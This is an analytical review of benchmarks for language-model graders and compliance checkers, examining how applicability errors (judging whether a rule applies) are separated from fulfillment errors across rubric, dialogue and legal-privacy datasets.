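To measure fulfillment on the same criterion, Rao and Callison-Burch drop every case in which either the grader's label or the reference label is N/A, which leaves 81 cases. The grader matched the reference level exactly in 32 of them (39.5%) and was within one level in 70 (86.4%). Weighted kappa is 0.549.

The grader's scores of 0.549 for fulfillment and 0.412 for applicability aren't directly comparable, because only the fulfillment score gives partial credit for near misses. Applicability has no near misses, since a criterion either applies or doesn't. Without partial credit, the published counts for the 81 cases give a kappa of 0.15 for fulfillment. If the four levels are merged into two, vague and specific, kappa is 0.46. Fulfillment can therefore score well below applicability, slightly above it or clearly above it, depending on how agreement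 is calculated. The two-level version is probably the fairest comparison, because it is also a yes-or-no judgment, and it shows hardly any difference.

Dropping 19 cases also hides applicability errors. Six of these cases are correct N/A verdicts, and the other 13 are errors about whether the criterion applies. If N/A counts as a label like any other, the grader was right in 38 of 100 cases, so overall accuracy barely changes. But the accuracy figures for specificity leave out those 13 errors, out of the grader's 62 on this criterion. The errors still affect the scores, which follow the grader's N/A verdicts whether or not they are correct.

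Subtracting the counts for the 81 cases from those for the full dataset shows where the wrong exclusions fell.

| Reference level | Cases | Grader chose N/A | Grader chose a level | Right level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very vague | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Somewhat vague | 27 | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| Moderately specific | 26 | 5 | 21 | 0 |
| Very specific | 25 | 0 | 25 | 24 |

All ten came from the two middle levels, where the grader was also least accurate when it did choose a level. If it had rated those ten replies as accurately as the others at their levels, it would have got about one right, and exact agreement would have been about 36% instead of 39.5%. Excluding these hard cases made the grader look slightly better at judging fulfillment than it was.

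The applicability errors had little effect on the average score, though, because the excluded replies were only slightly worse than the rest. With the framework's values for the four levels (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), the correct average for specificity is 0.56 over all 91 applicable cases and 0.57 over the 81 that the grader kept. Generous ratings had a much larger effect, raising the average for those 81 cases to 0.81. The grader rated 47 replies too high and only 2 too low, and it rated every moderately specific reply as very specific.

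### How much nine cases can show

All the figures on applicability depend on nine N/A cases. The grader recognized six of them, and a standard 95% interval for that share runs from about 35% to 88%. Kappa would have been 0.48 if the grader had recognized one more case and 0.34 if it had recognized one fewer.

The reference labels could be wrong too. A second annotator, whom the paper doesn't identify, labeled 50 of the conversations from the written guidelines without seeing the first labels. Both sets of labels mark the same three cases N/A and give a level to the other 47. On those 47, weighted kappa between the two sets was 0.565, almost the same as the grader's 0.549 on its 81 cases. The two sets agreed more on whether specificity mattered than on how specific the reply was, which suggests that a vague condition doesn't explain the grader's ten wrong exclusions. However, three shared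 N/A labels are very few, and even with no disagreements over N/A in 50 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Grading synthetic text may be easier or harder than grading real conversations. Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately included some questions on the boundary between asking for a definition and asking for advice, so nine in 100 doesn't measure how often the issue comes up in practice. These results are also for only one grader. Rao and Callison-Burch tried GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.1-8B on 80 of the conversations, but they report those models' N/A verdicts only as part of an accuracy figure pooled over all six criteria.

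### Recovering from errors that nobody made

The reference labels in CHARM-100 mark when specificity doesn't apply, but a dataset's labels can lose that information even when annotators supplied it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary language models with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on public datasets with human ratings. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

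The FED dataset contains conversations with chatbots, along with some in which a person took the chatbot's part. Five crowd workers rated each conversation on criteria that include "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes." They could answer no, somewhat, yes or N/A. This criterion has an unstated condition, which is that the system made an error. In a sample of 25 conversations, 29 of the 125 ratings for this criterion were N/A, and most of those came with a note that the system had made no error.

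The reference labels exclude these 29 answers. Each label is the average of the remaining ratings, rounded to the nearest level, so every conversation gets a label as though the criterion applied. At least one label is based on a single worker's rating, which means the other four answered N/A.

The graders could choose an option worded "Cannot assess / not applicable", and all five used it often.

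| Grader | Chose the option, out of 25 | Chose a level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 5 |
| Decider | 18 | 7 |
| Jev | 17 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 14 |

The study leaves these abstentions out of the denominator, so its accuracy figures don't measure whether they were right. The human ratings suggest that many were. Seven conversations received two or more N/A answers, which made up 21 of their 35 ratings. Jev abstained on all seven, on seven of the eight conversations with a single N/A answer, and on three of the ten with none. Only 15 conversations received any N/A answer, so Gemini must have abstained on at least five that every worker had rated. The graders therefore seem to have excluded this criterion more readily than people did, as Gemini-3-Flash did with specificity in CHARM-100. Here, though, the option's wording also covers missing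 evidence.

Such a label can count against a grader that does choose a level. For example, in a conversation where the chatbot makes no mistake, four workers might answer N/A while the fifth takes a clumsy sentence for an error, thinks the chatbot recovered well and answers yes. The reference label is then yes. A grader that finds no error, and therefore no recovery, might answer no. The results will show that it underrated the chatbot's recovery by two levels, when the disagreement is about whether there was anything to recover from. A grader that abstains agrees with four of the five workers but gets no credit for it.

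The researchers also ran both decision models in a mode called Score, which offers only the levels and no way to abstain, so those versions had to rate recovery from errors even in conversations that had none.

It is harder to say how often this happened. Jev answered "no" in all eight conversations where it chose a level, and the Decider answered "no" in all seven where it chose one. All of these answers counted as wrong, and "no" could never have been right, because Jev's counts imply that 18 of the 25 labels are "yes", seven are "somewhat" and none is "no". Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the numeric ratings came mainly from workers who had seen an error. If so, the label describes recovery given that an error occurred, a condition the criterion doesn't state. But seven of Jev's eight wrong answers were on conversations where no worker had chosen N/A. Either Jev misjudged a recovery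 that people had seen, or the workers had answered "yes" to a conversation without errors because they read the criterion as "nothing went wrong". The ratings don't record which errors a worker saw, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

The same problem appears more clearly in another of the study's datasets, although the example is just as small. Each chatbot reply in it is supposed to draw on a given fact, and one criterion is whether the reply uses that fact well. Three of the twelve sampled contexts, with 18 replies in total, have the placeholder "_nofact" instead of a fact. Human raters marked the criterion as met for all 18 replies, unanimously for 17. Jev marked it unmet for 16, and each of the three language models marked it unmet for 12 or 13. Gemini's explanation in one case was that no fact had been supplied, so the reply could not have used one. The Decider agreed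 with the raters on 16 of the 18.

The criterion plainly doesn't apply to any of these replies. With only two labels available, the raters treated "nothing to use" as a pass, and most of the graders treated it as a failure. These 16 cases make up 14% of Jev's errors on that dataset, and each looks as if Jev failed to notice that a reply used its fact.

People also seem to give full marks when a criterion doesn't apply and they have no way to say so. In a dataset of assistant replies, Jev abstained on factual correctness for eight replies, most of which made few factual claims. One said only that the assistant was glad to have helped. The annotators had no option to abstain, and they gave six of the eight replies the top label, which means that a reply contains all the relevant facts and no errors.

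The wording of an abstention option may also affect how often graders use it. On two sets of yes-or-no criteria, about chemistry answers and medical advice, graders could answer CANNOT_ASSESS if the evidence was insufficient, but were instructed to do so rarely. No grader chose it in 1,225 cases. On the other datasets, where the option mentioned "not applicable", each grader chose it between 12 and 36 times. However, the criteria and scales also differed, and the researchers didn't test both wordings on the same cases.

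### Benchmarks with only two labels

Two large tests of graders from 2026 have no third label for criteria that don't apply. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a grader an instruction, a reply and one criterion, and asks whether the reply satisfies the criterion. Its 3,486 cases come from existing tests of how well models follow instructions. It defines the correct answer as 1 if the reply satisfies the criterion and 0 otherwise. Read literally, "otherwise" includes every case in which the criterion doesn't apply, but in practice the answer depends on how the models that produced the labels understood the criterion.

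Four grader models first went through each full list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues discarded every case on which all four agreed. The four then graded each remaining criterion by itself. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy part of the benchmark. If they still disagreed, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their arguments and decided. Cases on which these two agreed became the hard part, and the researchers discarded the rest.

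The main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the satisfied criteria that a grader correctly identifies and the unsatisfied criteria that it correctly identifies. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a grader, scored 84.41% on the easy cases and 55.97% on the hard ones. The best score on the hard cases was o3's 84.81%, which is somewhat inflated because o3 had helped to decide the labels. In a sample of 160 cases from both parts, the labels matched human judgments 85.0% of the time.

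GPT-4o's 55.97% is barely better than guessing, but a developer can't tell from the score what to fix. The hard cases are hard because capable models disagreed about them, and two models can disagree about a criterion because they read either its condition or the reply differently. Over 40% of the benchmark concerns instructions in system prompts, where conditional rules are common, so both sources of disagreement are plausible. The way the benchmark was built could also hide applicability errors. If o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both treat a condition as true when it is false, their mistake becomes the reference label, and a grader that reads the condition correctly may be marked wrong. If they disagree about the condition and reach different verdicts, the case drops out.

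The other benchmark, RuVerBench, has human labels throughout. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 1,615 cases from research reports written by AI systems and 843 from the records of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators labeled each case as satisfied or not satisfied. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest. The best graders were Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on coding records, with 89.4%. The best graders do about as well as trained people, since the two annotator groups averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records against the final labels.

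The researchers did find applicability errors when they read through the graders' mistakes. They report that GPT-5.4, on coding records, often turned "optional or untriggered conditions into requirements", meaning that it applied criteria that didn't apply and marked them unmet. They give no count of these errors and group them with fulfillment errors in which a grader demanded something the criterion didn't ask for, such as a particular wording.

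The scoring helps explain how the top grader on coding records can have this habit. Of the 843 coding cases, 698 are satisfied and 145 are not. Since balanced accuracy gives each group half the weight, wrongly failing one satisfied case lowers the score by about 0.07 percentage points, while wrongly passing one unsatisfied case lowers it by about 0.34. These figures are approximate because the benchmark calculates balanced accuracy separately for four categories and averages the results. If the reference label for an untriggered rule is "satisfied", a strict grader can apply many rules that don't apply with little effect on its score.

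It is unclear whether the reference label in such cases is "satisfied", because the annotators and the graders had different instructions. The annotators were to label a case as satisfied only if they found positive evidence, not merely because they saw no violation. That suggests "not satisfied" for a rule that was never triggered. The graders' instructions for coding records define failure as violating a requirement or not following it "when it should apply", which suggests "satisfied". A grader that follows its own instructions perfectly could therefore disagree with the annotators about an untriggered rule, and the benchmark would count that as an error by the grader.

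Even when the instructions are the same, two labels may not be enough to tell what went wrong. Coding agents often work under a rule to read a file before editing it. Suppose an agent searches a file for a function's name, sees the three lines that contain it, and then replaces the whole file. The grader marks the rule as violated, but the reference label is "satisfied".

The annotators may have thought that replacing a file isn't editing it, so the rule didn't apply, and chosen "satisfied" for lack of a better label. In that case the grader made an applicability error. Alternatively, the annotators and the grader may both have treated the rule as applicable, but only the annotators counted the search as reading the file. That would be a fulfillment error. The rule needs a definition of "edit" in the first case and of "read" in the second.

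The grader's written justification might show whether an error concerned applicability or fulfillment. RuVerBench requires a justification with every verdict, so someone could use them to sort the errors by hand. But the annotators' reasoning matters just as much, and the final label doesn't include it.

Changing the grader's strictness doesn't separate the two explanations either. Peng and colleagues tried instructing the grader to pass a criterion only if the agent satisfied it explicitly and completely. On a fifth of the coding cases, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A stricter grader might catch more incomplete work but also fail more agents for ignoring rules that never applied to them. Both effects change the same score, so they can offset each other.

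## Compliance tests that score the governing rule and the violation separately

One way to tell applicability errors from fulfillment errors is to make the grader name the rule it is applying. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, do this for automated contact-center agents, which handle customers' calls for a company. The grader receives a dialogue and a guideline document. For each of the agent's turns, it names the guideline that governs the turn and says whether the turn violates it. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025), concerns Android apps.)

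The document contains three kinds of guideline. Universal guidelines, such as showing empathy, apply throughout the call. Workflow guidelines list the steps for a particular request, such as booking a flight. Condition guidelines pair a trigger with an action, such as transferring customers as soon as they ask for a human. Workflow steps are also conditional, though less obviously, because each applies only once the call reaches it.

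### Dialogues with planted violations

Yang and colleagues started with real companies' guidelines for airlines, healthcare and insurance, and had a language model expand them into a larger pool. A model then altered copies of the workflow and condition guidelines so that they conflicted with the originals. For each dialogue, the researchers replaced 30% of the workflow guidelines with altered versions, and half the time they also replaced one condition guideline.

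Three models then produced the dialogue. One played the customer and steered the call toward the altered guidelines. A second, the selector, picked a guideline for each turn, and a third wrote the agent's reply following it. If the selector picked an altered guideline, the turn counts as a violation of the original, which is the version the grader sees. The benchmark has 318 dialogues, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each.

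This method labels every turn without human annotators, but the label for the governing guideline only records which guideline the selector picked, even if that guideline's condition is false. In one insurance call, a customer who is waiting for a human agent asks how to reach emergency services in case something urgent comes up. The agent replies with the number of a suicide crisis line. According to the reference label, the guideline for customers who express an intent to harm themselves governs this turn, and the agent complied with it. GPT-5 marked the turn as a violation on the grounds that the customer had expressed no such intent. Yang and colleagues agree that the condition was false but count GPT-5's verdict as an error because offering the number does no harm. With a third label, the correct verdict on that guideline would be "not applicable".

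Some violation labels are also open to dispute. To make the benchmark hard, the researchers kept an altered guideline only if it noticeably changed the agent's reply and a judge model, shown the original guideline, failed to detect a violation. This filter selects subtle violations, but it also lets through replies that violate nothing. One airline guideline says to transfer callers who want compensation for a damaged mobility aid "to a human agent or claims workflow". In one reply, the agent apologizes to a caller with a damaged wheelchair and starts taking the claim itself. GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow, but the reference label is "violation" because the agent didn't transfer the caller. A human expert agreed with the judge model on 84 of 100 airline replies. Yang and colleagues don't report how the two differed on the other 16, so the share of doubtful violation labels is unknown.

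### What the three metrics count

Strict guideline accuracy is the share of compliant turns for which the grader names the right guideline and reports no violation. Violation detection accuracy is the share of violating turns that the grader flags, even if it names the wrong guideline. Conversation-level accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the grader gets both the guideline and the verdict right on every turn.

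| Turn | Guideline named | Verdict | Strict guideline accuracy | Violation detection accuracy | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Wrong | Right | Error | Not counted | Fails |
| Compliant | Right | Wrong | Error | Not counted | Fails |
| Violated | Wrong | Right | Not counted | Success | Fails |
| Violated | Right | Wrong | Not counted | Error | Fails |

In another insurance call, the customer asks for a human, the agent says it is transferring the call, and the customer thanks it. The agent replies, "You're very welcome", thanks her for calling and wishes her a safe day. According to the reference label, the workflow step for ending a call politely governs this last turn, and the agent complied with it. GPT-5 also found no violation but named the guideline on requests for a human as the governing one. Strict guideline accuracy counts this as an error, even though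 GPT-5 judged the agent's conduct correctly. Violation detection accuracy excludes the turn because it contains no violation. Conversation-level accuracy counts the whole dialogue as a failure, even if GPT-5 got every other turn right.

Suppose the agent had ended the call rudely, and GPT-5 had flagged the turn but still named the guideline on requests for a human. The turn would count as a success in violation detection accuracy and be left out of strict guideline accuracy, and the dialogue would still fail.

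Strict guideline accuracy therefore mixes wrong guidelines with false alarms. Reporting how often the grader names the right guideline, whatever its verdict, would separate them. Violation detection accuracy is also easy to inflate, since a grader that flags every turn scores 100%. One small reward model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, came close to this in healthcare, where it flagged 96.33% of the violated turns but cleared only 14.29% of the compliant ones. Reward models can't name a guideline, so they only had to give the right verdict. Conversation-level accuracy can't be inflated this way, but it counts every kind of error equally and falls quickly as dialogues get longer. If a grader is right on 93% of turns and its errors are independent, it gets every turn of a ten-turn dialogue right only 48% of the time.

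### The graders' scores

Each cell gives the percentages for healthcare, insurance and airlines, in that order.

| Grader | Strict guideline accuracy | Violation detection accuracy | Conversation-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 92.4 / 91.7 / 87.7 | 94.8 / 95.3 / 90.6 | 57.1 / 51.3 / 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3 / 85.7 / 78.2 | 90.4 / 88.9 / 81.8 | 39.4 / 28.8 / 21.2 |
| GLM-5 | 86.2 / 84.6 / 79.3 | 88.2 / 91.9 / 86.5 | 33.3 / 31.1 / 31.4 |
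| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.4 / 78.7 / 73.4 | 89.5 / 93.1 / 86.9 | 22.9 / 17.6 / 25.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.0 / 85.5 / 86.5 | 82.5 / 86.3 / 84.8 | 39.7 / 33.9 / 42.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 / 91.9 / 91.7 | 77.7 / 83.9 / 81.1 | 28.4 / 30.0 / 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 92.4 / 90.8 / 87.3 | 80.5 / 86.3 / 82.3 | 36.5 / 40.4 / 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 / 82.7 / 83.5 | 57.0 / 54.9 / 50.6 | 17.7 / 11.3 / 17.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 / 48.6 / 44.4 | 26.0 / 32.0 / 28.2 | 1.8 / 1.7 / 1.2 |
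| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87.1 / 89.1 / 88.6 | 88.7 / 86.6 / 88.5 | 45.7 / 39.4 / 51.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that detecting violations is the main bottleneck. Nine of the 15 general-purpose models they tested, including GPT-5 and most of the Qwen models, did score lower on violations than on guidelines in all three domains. But Gemini-3-pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 scored lower on guidelines in all three, and the other two models had mixed results. Newer models have since replaced most of these graders, and which score is lower varies so much between developers that it is hard to guess how the newer models would do.

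A compliant turn requires two correct answers and a violated turn only one, which lowers strict guideline accuracy. But the researchers chose the violations because they had fooled a judge model, and they didn't select the compliant turns for difficulty. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so a gap of a few points in either direction is weak evidence of which task is harder.

The last row of the table shows a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers trained on 1,400 examples from the airline domain, with explanations by GPT-5. Training roughly doubled its strict guideline accuracy and tripled its violation detection accuracy on new airline dialogues, and it helped almost as much in the two domains the model hadn't trained on. A small model can therefore probably learn both tasks. However, the same pipeline produced the training and test dialogues, so the model may have partly learned how the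 selector tends to pick a guideline.

### How the wrong guideline hides a violation

The researchers manually sorted 464 GPT-5 errors into eight types, and the most common was choosing the wrong guideline or workflow step. It accounted for 119 of the 208 errors on compliant turns and 180 of the 256 missed violations. These results appear to conflict with GPT-5's scores, which suggest that it is good at finding the right guideline and poor at spotting violations.

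A grader that picks the wrong guideline can miss a violation, because the agent's mistake often resembles a different step of the workflow. GPT-5 matches the turn to that step, finds that the agent followed it correctly, and reports no violation. Choosing the wrong guideline therefore lowers violation detection accuracy, even though that metric ignores which guideline the grader names.

Averaged over the three domains, GPT-5 was wrong on 7.9% of compliant turns and missed 19.1% of violations. If the reviewed errors are typical, choosing the wrong guideline caused errors on roughly 4.5% of compliant turns and 13.4% of violated ones, while all other causes account for about 3.4% and 5.7%. GPT-5 therefore missed violations largely because it chose the wrong guideline, and it made this mistake mainly on turns where the benchmark doesn't score the choice of guideline separately. It may have chosen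 the wrong guideline on more than 13.4% of violated turns, because the benchmark counts a violation flagged under the wrong guideline as a success.

The remaining errors are closer to pure fulfillment errors. On compliant turns, GPT-5 was often too strict. When a customer asked for documents covering "this year's policy term" and the agent repeated that phrase back, GPT-5 faulted the agent for not giving exact dates. On violated turns, it was too lenient. In healthcare, for instance, it overlooked missing actions such as asking the customer to upload a document.

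### Does the US health privacy law apply?

Legal cases separate the two questions more clearly, because a court has to decide whether a law applies to a case before deciding whether anyone broke it. *GOLDCOIN* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on each question separately, using real US court cases about privacy and the HIPAA privacy rule, which restricts how health insurers, hospitals and doctors share patients' information. For applicability, the models judged 107 cases to which HIPAA applies and 107 to which it doesn't. For compliance, they judged only the 107 cases to which it applies. HIPAA permits the sharing in 87 of these and forbids it in 20.

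GPT-4 was right on 96.7% of the applicability cases and 78.5% of the compliance cases. Always answering "permitted" would have scored 81.3% on compliance, and GPT-4 recognized only nine of the 20 forbidden cases. Correcting for chance agreement widens the gap between the two tasks. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published results, is about 0.93 for applicability and 0.31 for compliance.

The four smaller models in the study, all from 2023, also scored higher on applicability than on compliance. Without special training, Llama 2 13B scored 91.1% on applicability and 65.4% on compliance. Training on invented HIPAA cases, plus real non-HIPAA cases for the applicability task, raised these scores to 99.5% and 76.6%.

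These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the choice of cases made applicability fairly easy to judge. Fan and colleagues found the cases outside HIPAA by searching a court database for privacy violations. One was a lawsuit against the US tax authority for disclosing a woman's tax return, where a model can rule out HIPAA just by noticing that the case has nothing to do with health. A harder test would include health information that the law doesn't cover, such as heart-rate data that a watch manufacturer collects directly from its customers.

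### "Permitted" and "not applicable" under the EU AI Act

In *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined the two questions into one with three possible answers: the law permits the conduct, prohibits it or doesn't apply. They found no real cases under the EU AI Act, so they started from an online questionnaire that helps organizations work out their obligations under it. They listed 3,000 paths through the questions and had GPT-4o write a short case for each. The Act permits the conduct in 1,029 cases, prohibits it in 971 and doesn't apply to 1,000.

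The published results by class cover two models with about seven billion parameters each. The first three columns below show recall, the percentage of each class that the model recognized. The last two are calculated from the published recall and precision (the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right). "Applicability" is how often the model was right about whether the Act applies. "Compliance" is how often it chose correctly between permitted and prohibited when the Act applies and the model didn't say otherwise.

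| Model and prompt | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Applicability | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, direct question | 0.5 | 50.6 | 99.9 | 56 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct question | 55.3 | 87.5 | 7.8 | 65 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step reasoning | 51.8 | 85.6 | 59.5 | 81 | 75 |

With a direct question, both models had an overall accuracy of almost exactly 50%, but they made opposite errors. Mistral-7B answered "not applicable" in about 847 of the 1,029 permitted cases. Qwen2.5-7B answered "permitted" 1,573 times, and 1,004 of those answers were wrong. It missed only 121 prohibited cases, so the Act didn't apply in at least 883 of the 1,004.

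This confusion is understandable, because neither answer reports a violation, and it is natural to say that a law permits an activity it doesn't cover. A grader that confuses the two can still find every violation, but it miscounts the cases that the law covers. If a regulator used these verdicts to estimate what share of the cases covered by the Act comply with it, the estimate would be 56% with Qwen2.5-7B's direct answers and 1% with Mistral-7B's. The correct figure is 51%.

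When answering directly, both models scored lower on applicability than on compliance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65% on applicability, slightly below the 67% it would have scored by always saying that the Act applies. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its applicability score above its compliance score, which hardly changed.

Larger models may not share this weakness. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) found that small models recognized permitted conduct less reliably than prohibited conduct in several legal areas, while larger models recognized both about equally well. The comparison doesn't cover "not applicable".

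The later *ContextLens* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues, checks applicability first. The model determines whether a case involves an AI system, then answers ten questions on matters such as the organization's role and whether the system falls into a high-risk category. A program with fixed rules turns the answers into permitted, prohibited or not applicable. On 600 of the AI Act cases (202 permitted, 187 prohibited and 211 not applicable), this method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71.2% with a direct question to 88.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 58.7% to 86.6%. The accuracy of o3-mini, which already reasons at length before it answers, rose only from 84.8% to 85.1%.

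Li and colleagues report overall accuracy and an average across the three classes but no results for each class, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating "not applicable" from "permitted". The method also had an unusual advantage. Its questions and rules come from the same questionnaire that *PrivaCI-Bench* used to create the cases, so the model only had to recover the answers from which GPT-4o had written each story. The method had no such help on cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and most of the larger models did worse with it than with a direct question. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 92.0% to 83.1%. The GDPR test has no cases outside the law's scope, so it can't show whether asking about applicability first prevents errors there.

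Part of the drop comes from treating missing information as a violation. If the model can't confirm any legal basis for using the data, the rules return "prohibited". In one case, Microsoft had told its users about an updated privacy policy, and the reference label was "permitted". Gemini-2.5-Flash found no consent and was "not sure" whether a contract covered the data, so the rules returned "prohibited". For the AI Act, the method also counts "none of the above" as missing information. But when the question is whether anyone has modified the system in one of three listed ways, "none of the above" can mean no. The finding that nearly every case lacks information therefore probably reflects some false conditions as well as missing facts.

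### Choosing a rule and judging a given rule

The grader in CompliBench has to pick one guideline from a whole document, while the graders in the legal tests receive one law and decide whether it applies. Rubric grading is usually closer to the legal task, so strict guideline accuracy is a poor estimate of a rubric grader's applicability errors.

When a grader picks the wrong guideline, it makes two applicability errors, because it excludes the guideline that governs the turn and applies one that doesn't. But the benchmark can also count an error where a rubric grader would make none. After the insurance customer asked for a human, the agent's friendly goodbye arguably fell under both the transfer guideline and the one on ending calls. A rubric grader could mark both as applicable, whereas GPT-5 had to choose one. The benchmark can also miss an applicability error. In the call about emergency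 services, a grader that names the self-harm guideline matches the reference label, even though that guideline's condition is false.

Fan and colleagues' experiments include both tasks. Before giving a verdict on compliance, their trained models had to name the relevant provision from the several hundred in HIPAA. Llama 2 13B was right about whether HIPAA applied 99.5% of the time, but it named the right provision in only 53.3% of cases. The other three models did so in 34.6% to 51.4% of cases. Llama 2 13B gave the right verdict in 76.6% of cases, so in at least 23% of cases its verdict was right even though it had named the wrong provision. A model can get most verdicts right without finding the right provision, because the correct verdict was "permitted" in 87 of 107 cases.

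Asking about each rule separately can make a model less accurate. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, tested models on 225 requests that employees might send to a company's AI system. Just under half violate exactly one of nine policies, such as a ban on requesting session cookies, and the rest violate none. An answer is correct only if it names exactly the policies that the request violates. gpt-oss-120B was right on 55.1% of requests when all nine policies were in one prompt, but on 27.6% when each policy had a separate prompt.

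When the model judged each policy in a separate prompt, it flagged about 97% of the non-compliant requests, compared with 92% when it saw all the policies together. But it identified the violated policy and no other for only 12% of these requests, compared with 56% when it saw the policies together. Small error rates add up when a model judges many rules separately. If it wrongly flags each of the eight other policies with an independent probability of 10%, it avoids all eight mistakes only 43% of the time. Seeing the policies together probably helps because the model can tell which one fits best.

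The wording of the question also matters. When Cisneros-Velarde asked whether a request was associated with the action that a policy forbids, instead of whether it complied with the policy, Llama 3.1 8B's score with separate prompts rose from 0% to 45.3%. None of these scores is impressive, since a model that called every request compliant would have scored about 53%.

A rubric grader that sees one criterion at a time could have the same problem. If 15 of a rubric's 20 criteria don't apply and the grader wrongly applies each of those 15 with a probability of 10%, it will wrongly apply 1.5 criteria per reply on average. A test like CompliBench would not reveal this, because the grader in that test names only one guideline per turn.

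## Experiments that change only the condition or the rule

Suppose a reply ignores the woman's warfarin and a grader marks the medicine criterion unmet. The verdict is correct, but a grader that only searches replies for warnings, without checking whether she takes a medicine, would give the same one. To tell the two graders apart, a tester can change her message so that she takes no medicine and keep the criterion and the reply the same. A grader that checks the condition will switch to "not applicable", while one that only searches for warnings will still answer "unmet".

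Changing the message and the reply separately gives four versions of the case. The last two columns show two faulty graders, one that never checks the condition and one that assumes the condition holds whenever the reply discusses medicines.

| User takes a medicine | Reply warns | Correct verdict | Never checks the condition | Infers the condition from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Met | Met | Met |
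| Yes | No | Unmet | Unmet | Not applicable |
| No | Yes | Not applicable | Met | Met |
| No | No | Not applicable | Unmet | Not applicable |

Both faulty graders are right in two of the four versions, so they have the same accuracy, but they fail on different versions. Changing only the user's message tests applicability, and changing only the reply to the woman on warfarin tests fulfillment. Scoring the versions in pairs is also stricter than scoring them one by one, because a grader that treats every criterion as applicable judges applicability correctly in half of the versions but never in both versions of a pair that differ only in the condition.

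Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used the same kind of crossed design to study three small open models. Their basic rule was to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. Under this rule a true condition always goes with "dog", so they also used a version with the two words swapped. They then copied internal activity from one prompt to another, layer by layer, and checked whether the output followed the truth of the condition or the answer word. It followed the condition when they copied activity in the middle layers, and the word when they copied it in later layers. The result met their strict criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. This suggests that, at least for very simple rules, checking a condition and acting on it are separate steps, and either could go wrong by itself.

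Most experiments of this type test models that answer or act, not graders. Both answering models and graders have to decide whether a rule applies, but an answering model then writes a reply, while a grader reads a finished one that may influence its decision. It is therefore safer to reuse the experimental designs for graders than to assume that graders have the same error rates.

### Removing the condition from an instruction

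The evaluator in *AGENTIF*, the benchmark built on agents' system prompts, checks whether a rule applies separately from whether the reply fulfills it. For each conditional rule, GPT-4o wrote a yes/no question about the condition and restated the requirement without it. The medicine criterion would become "Does the user say they take a medicine?" and "The reply warns about interactions." The evaluator checks the requirement only if the answer is yes, so a developer can see which of the two judgments was wrong. Qi and colleagues reviewed the evaluation methods by hand, but GPT-4o also answered the condition questions, and it can answer a well-written question wrongly.

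The benchmark's scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 15 models, which included GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, followed 24.3% to 41.5% of the conditional rules that the evaluator marked as triggered, and 45.6% to 59.8% of the unconditional rules.

To find out why conditional rules were harder, Qi and colleagues deleted the condition from every conditional rule that four of the models had failed, then ran the models again. For example, "If the user says they take a medicine, warn about interactions" would become "Warn about interactions." They attributed the original failure to the condition check if the model now complied, and to the requirement if it still failed. By this measure, over 30% of the failures came from the condition check.

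These are the answering model's equivalent of wrong exclusions, because the model ignored a rule that applied. The experiment can't detect the equivalent of wrong applications, in which the model follows a rule that nothing triggered, because the evaluator has already dropped that rule.

A model that complies only after the condition is deleted also did not necessarily misjudge the condition. Deleting it makes the instruction shorter, simpler and more prominent, and any change to a prompt can change the answer. Some models may therefore have complied the second time even though they judged the condition correctly the first time. Conversely, a model may have misjudged the condition and also be unable to meet the requirement, in which case the experiment reveals only the second problem.

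A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let c be the true share of failures that came from the condition, v the probability that such a failure disappears once the condition is gone, and r the probability that any other failure disappears. The share that disappears is then

f = c × v + (1 − c) × r, so c = (f − r) / (v − r)

The researchers' reading assumes that v is 1 and r is 0, which makes c equal to f. But these models followed only about 58% of unconditional rules. If v is 0.58 and r is 0, an f of 0.30 means that the condition caused 52% of the failures. If r is 0.20 instead, the condition caused 26% of them. Researchers could estimate r by rewording some failed unconditional rules and running them again. Without that estimate, 30% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on c.

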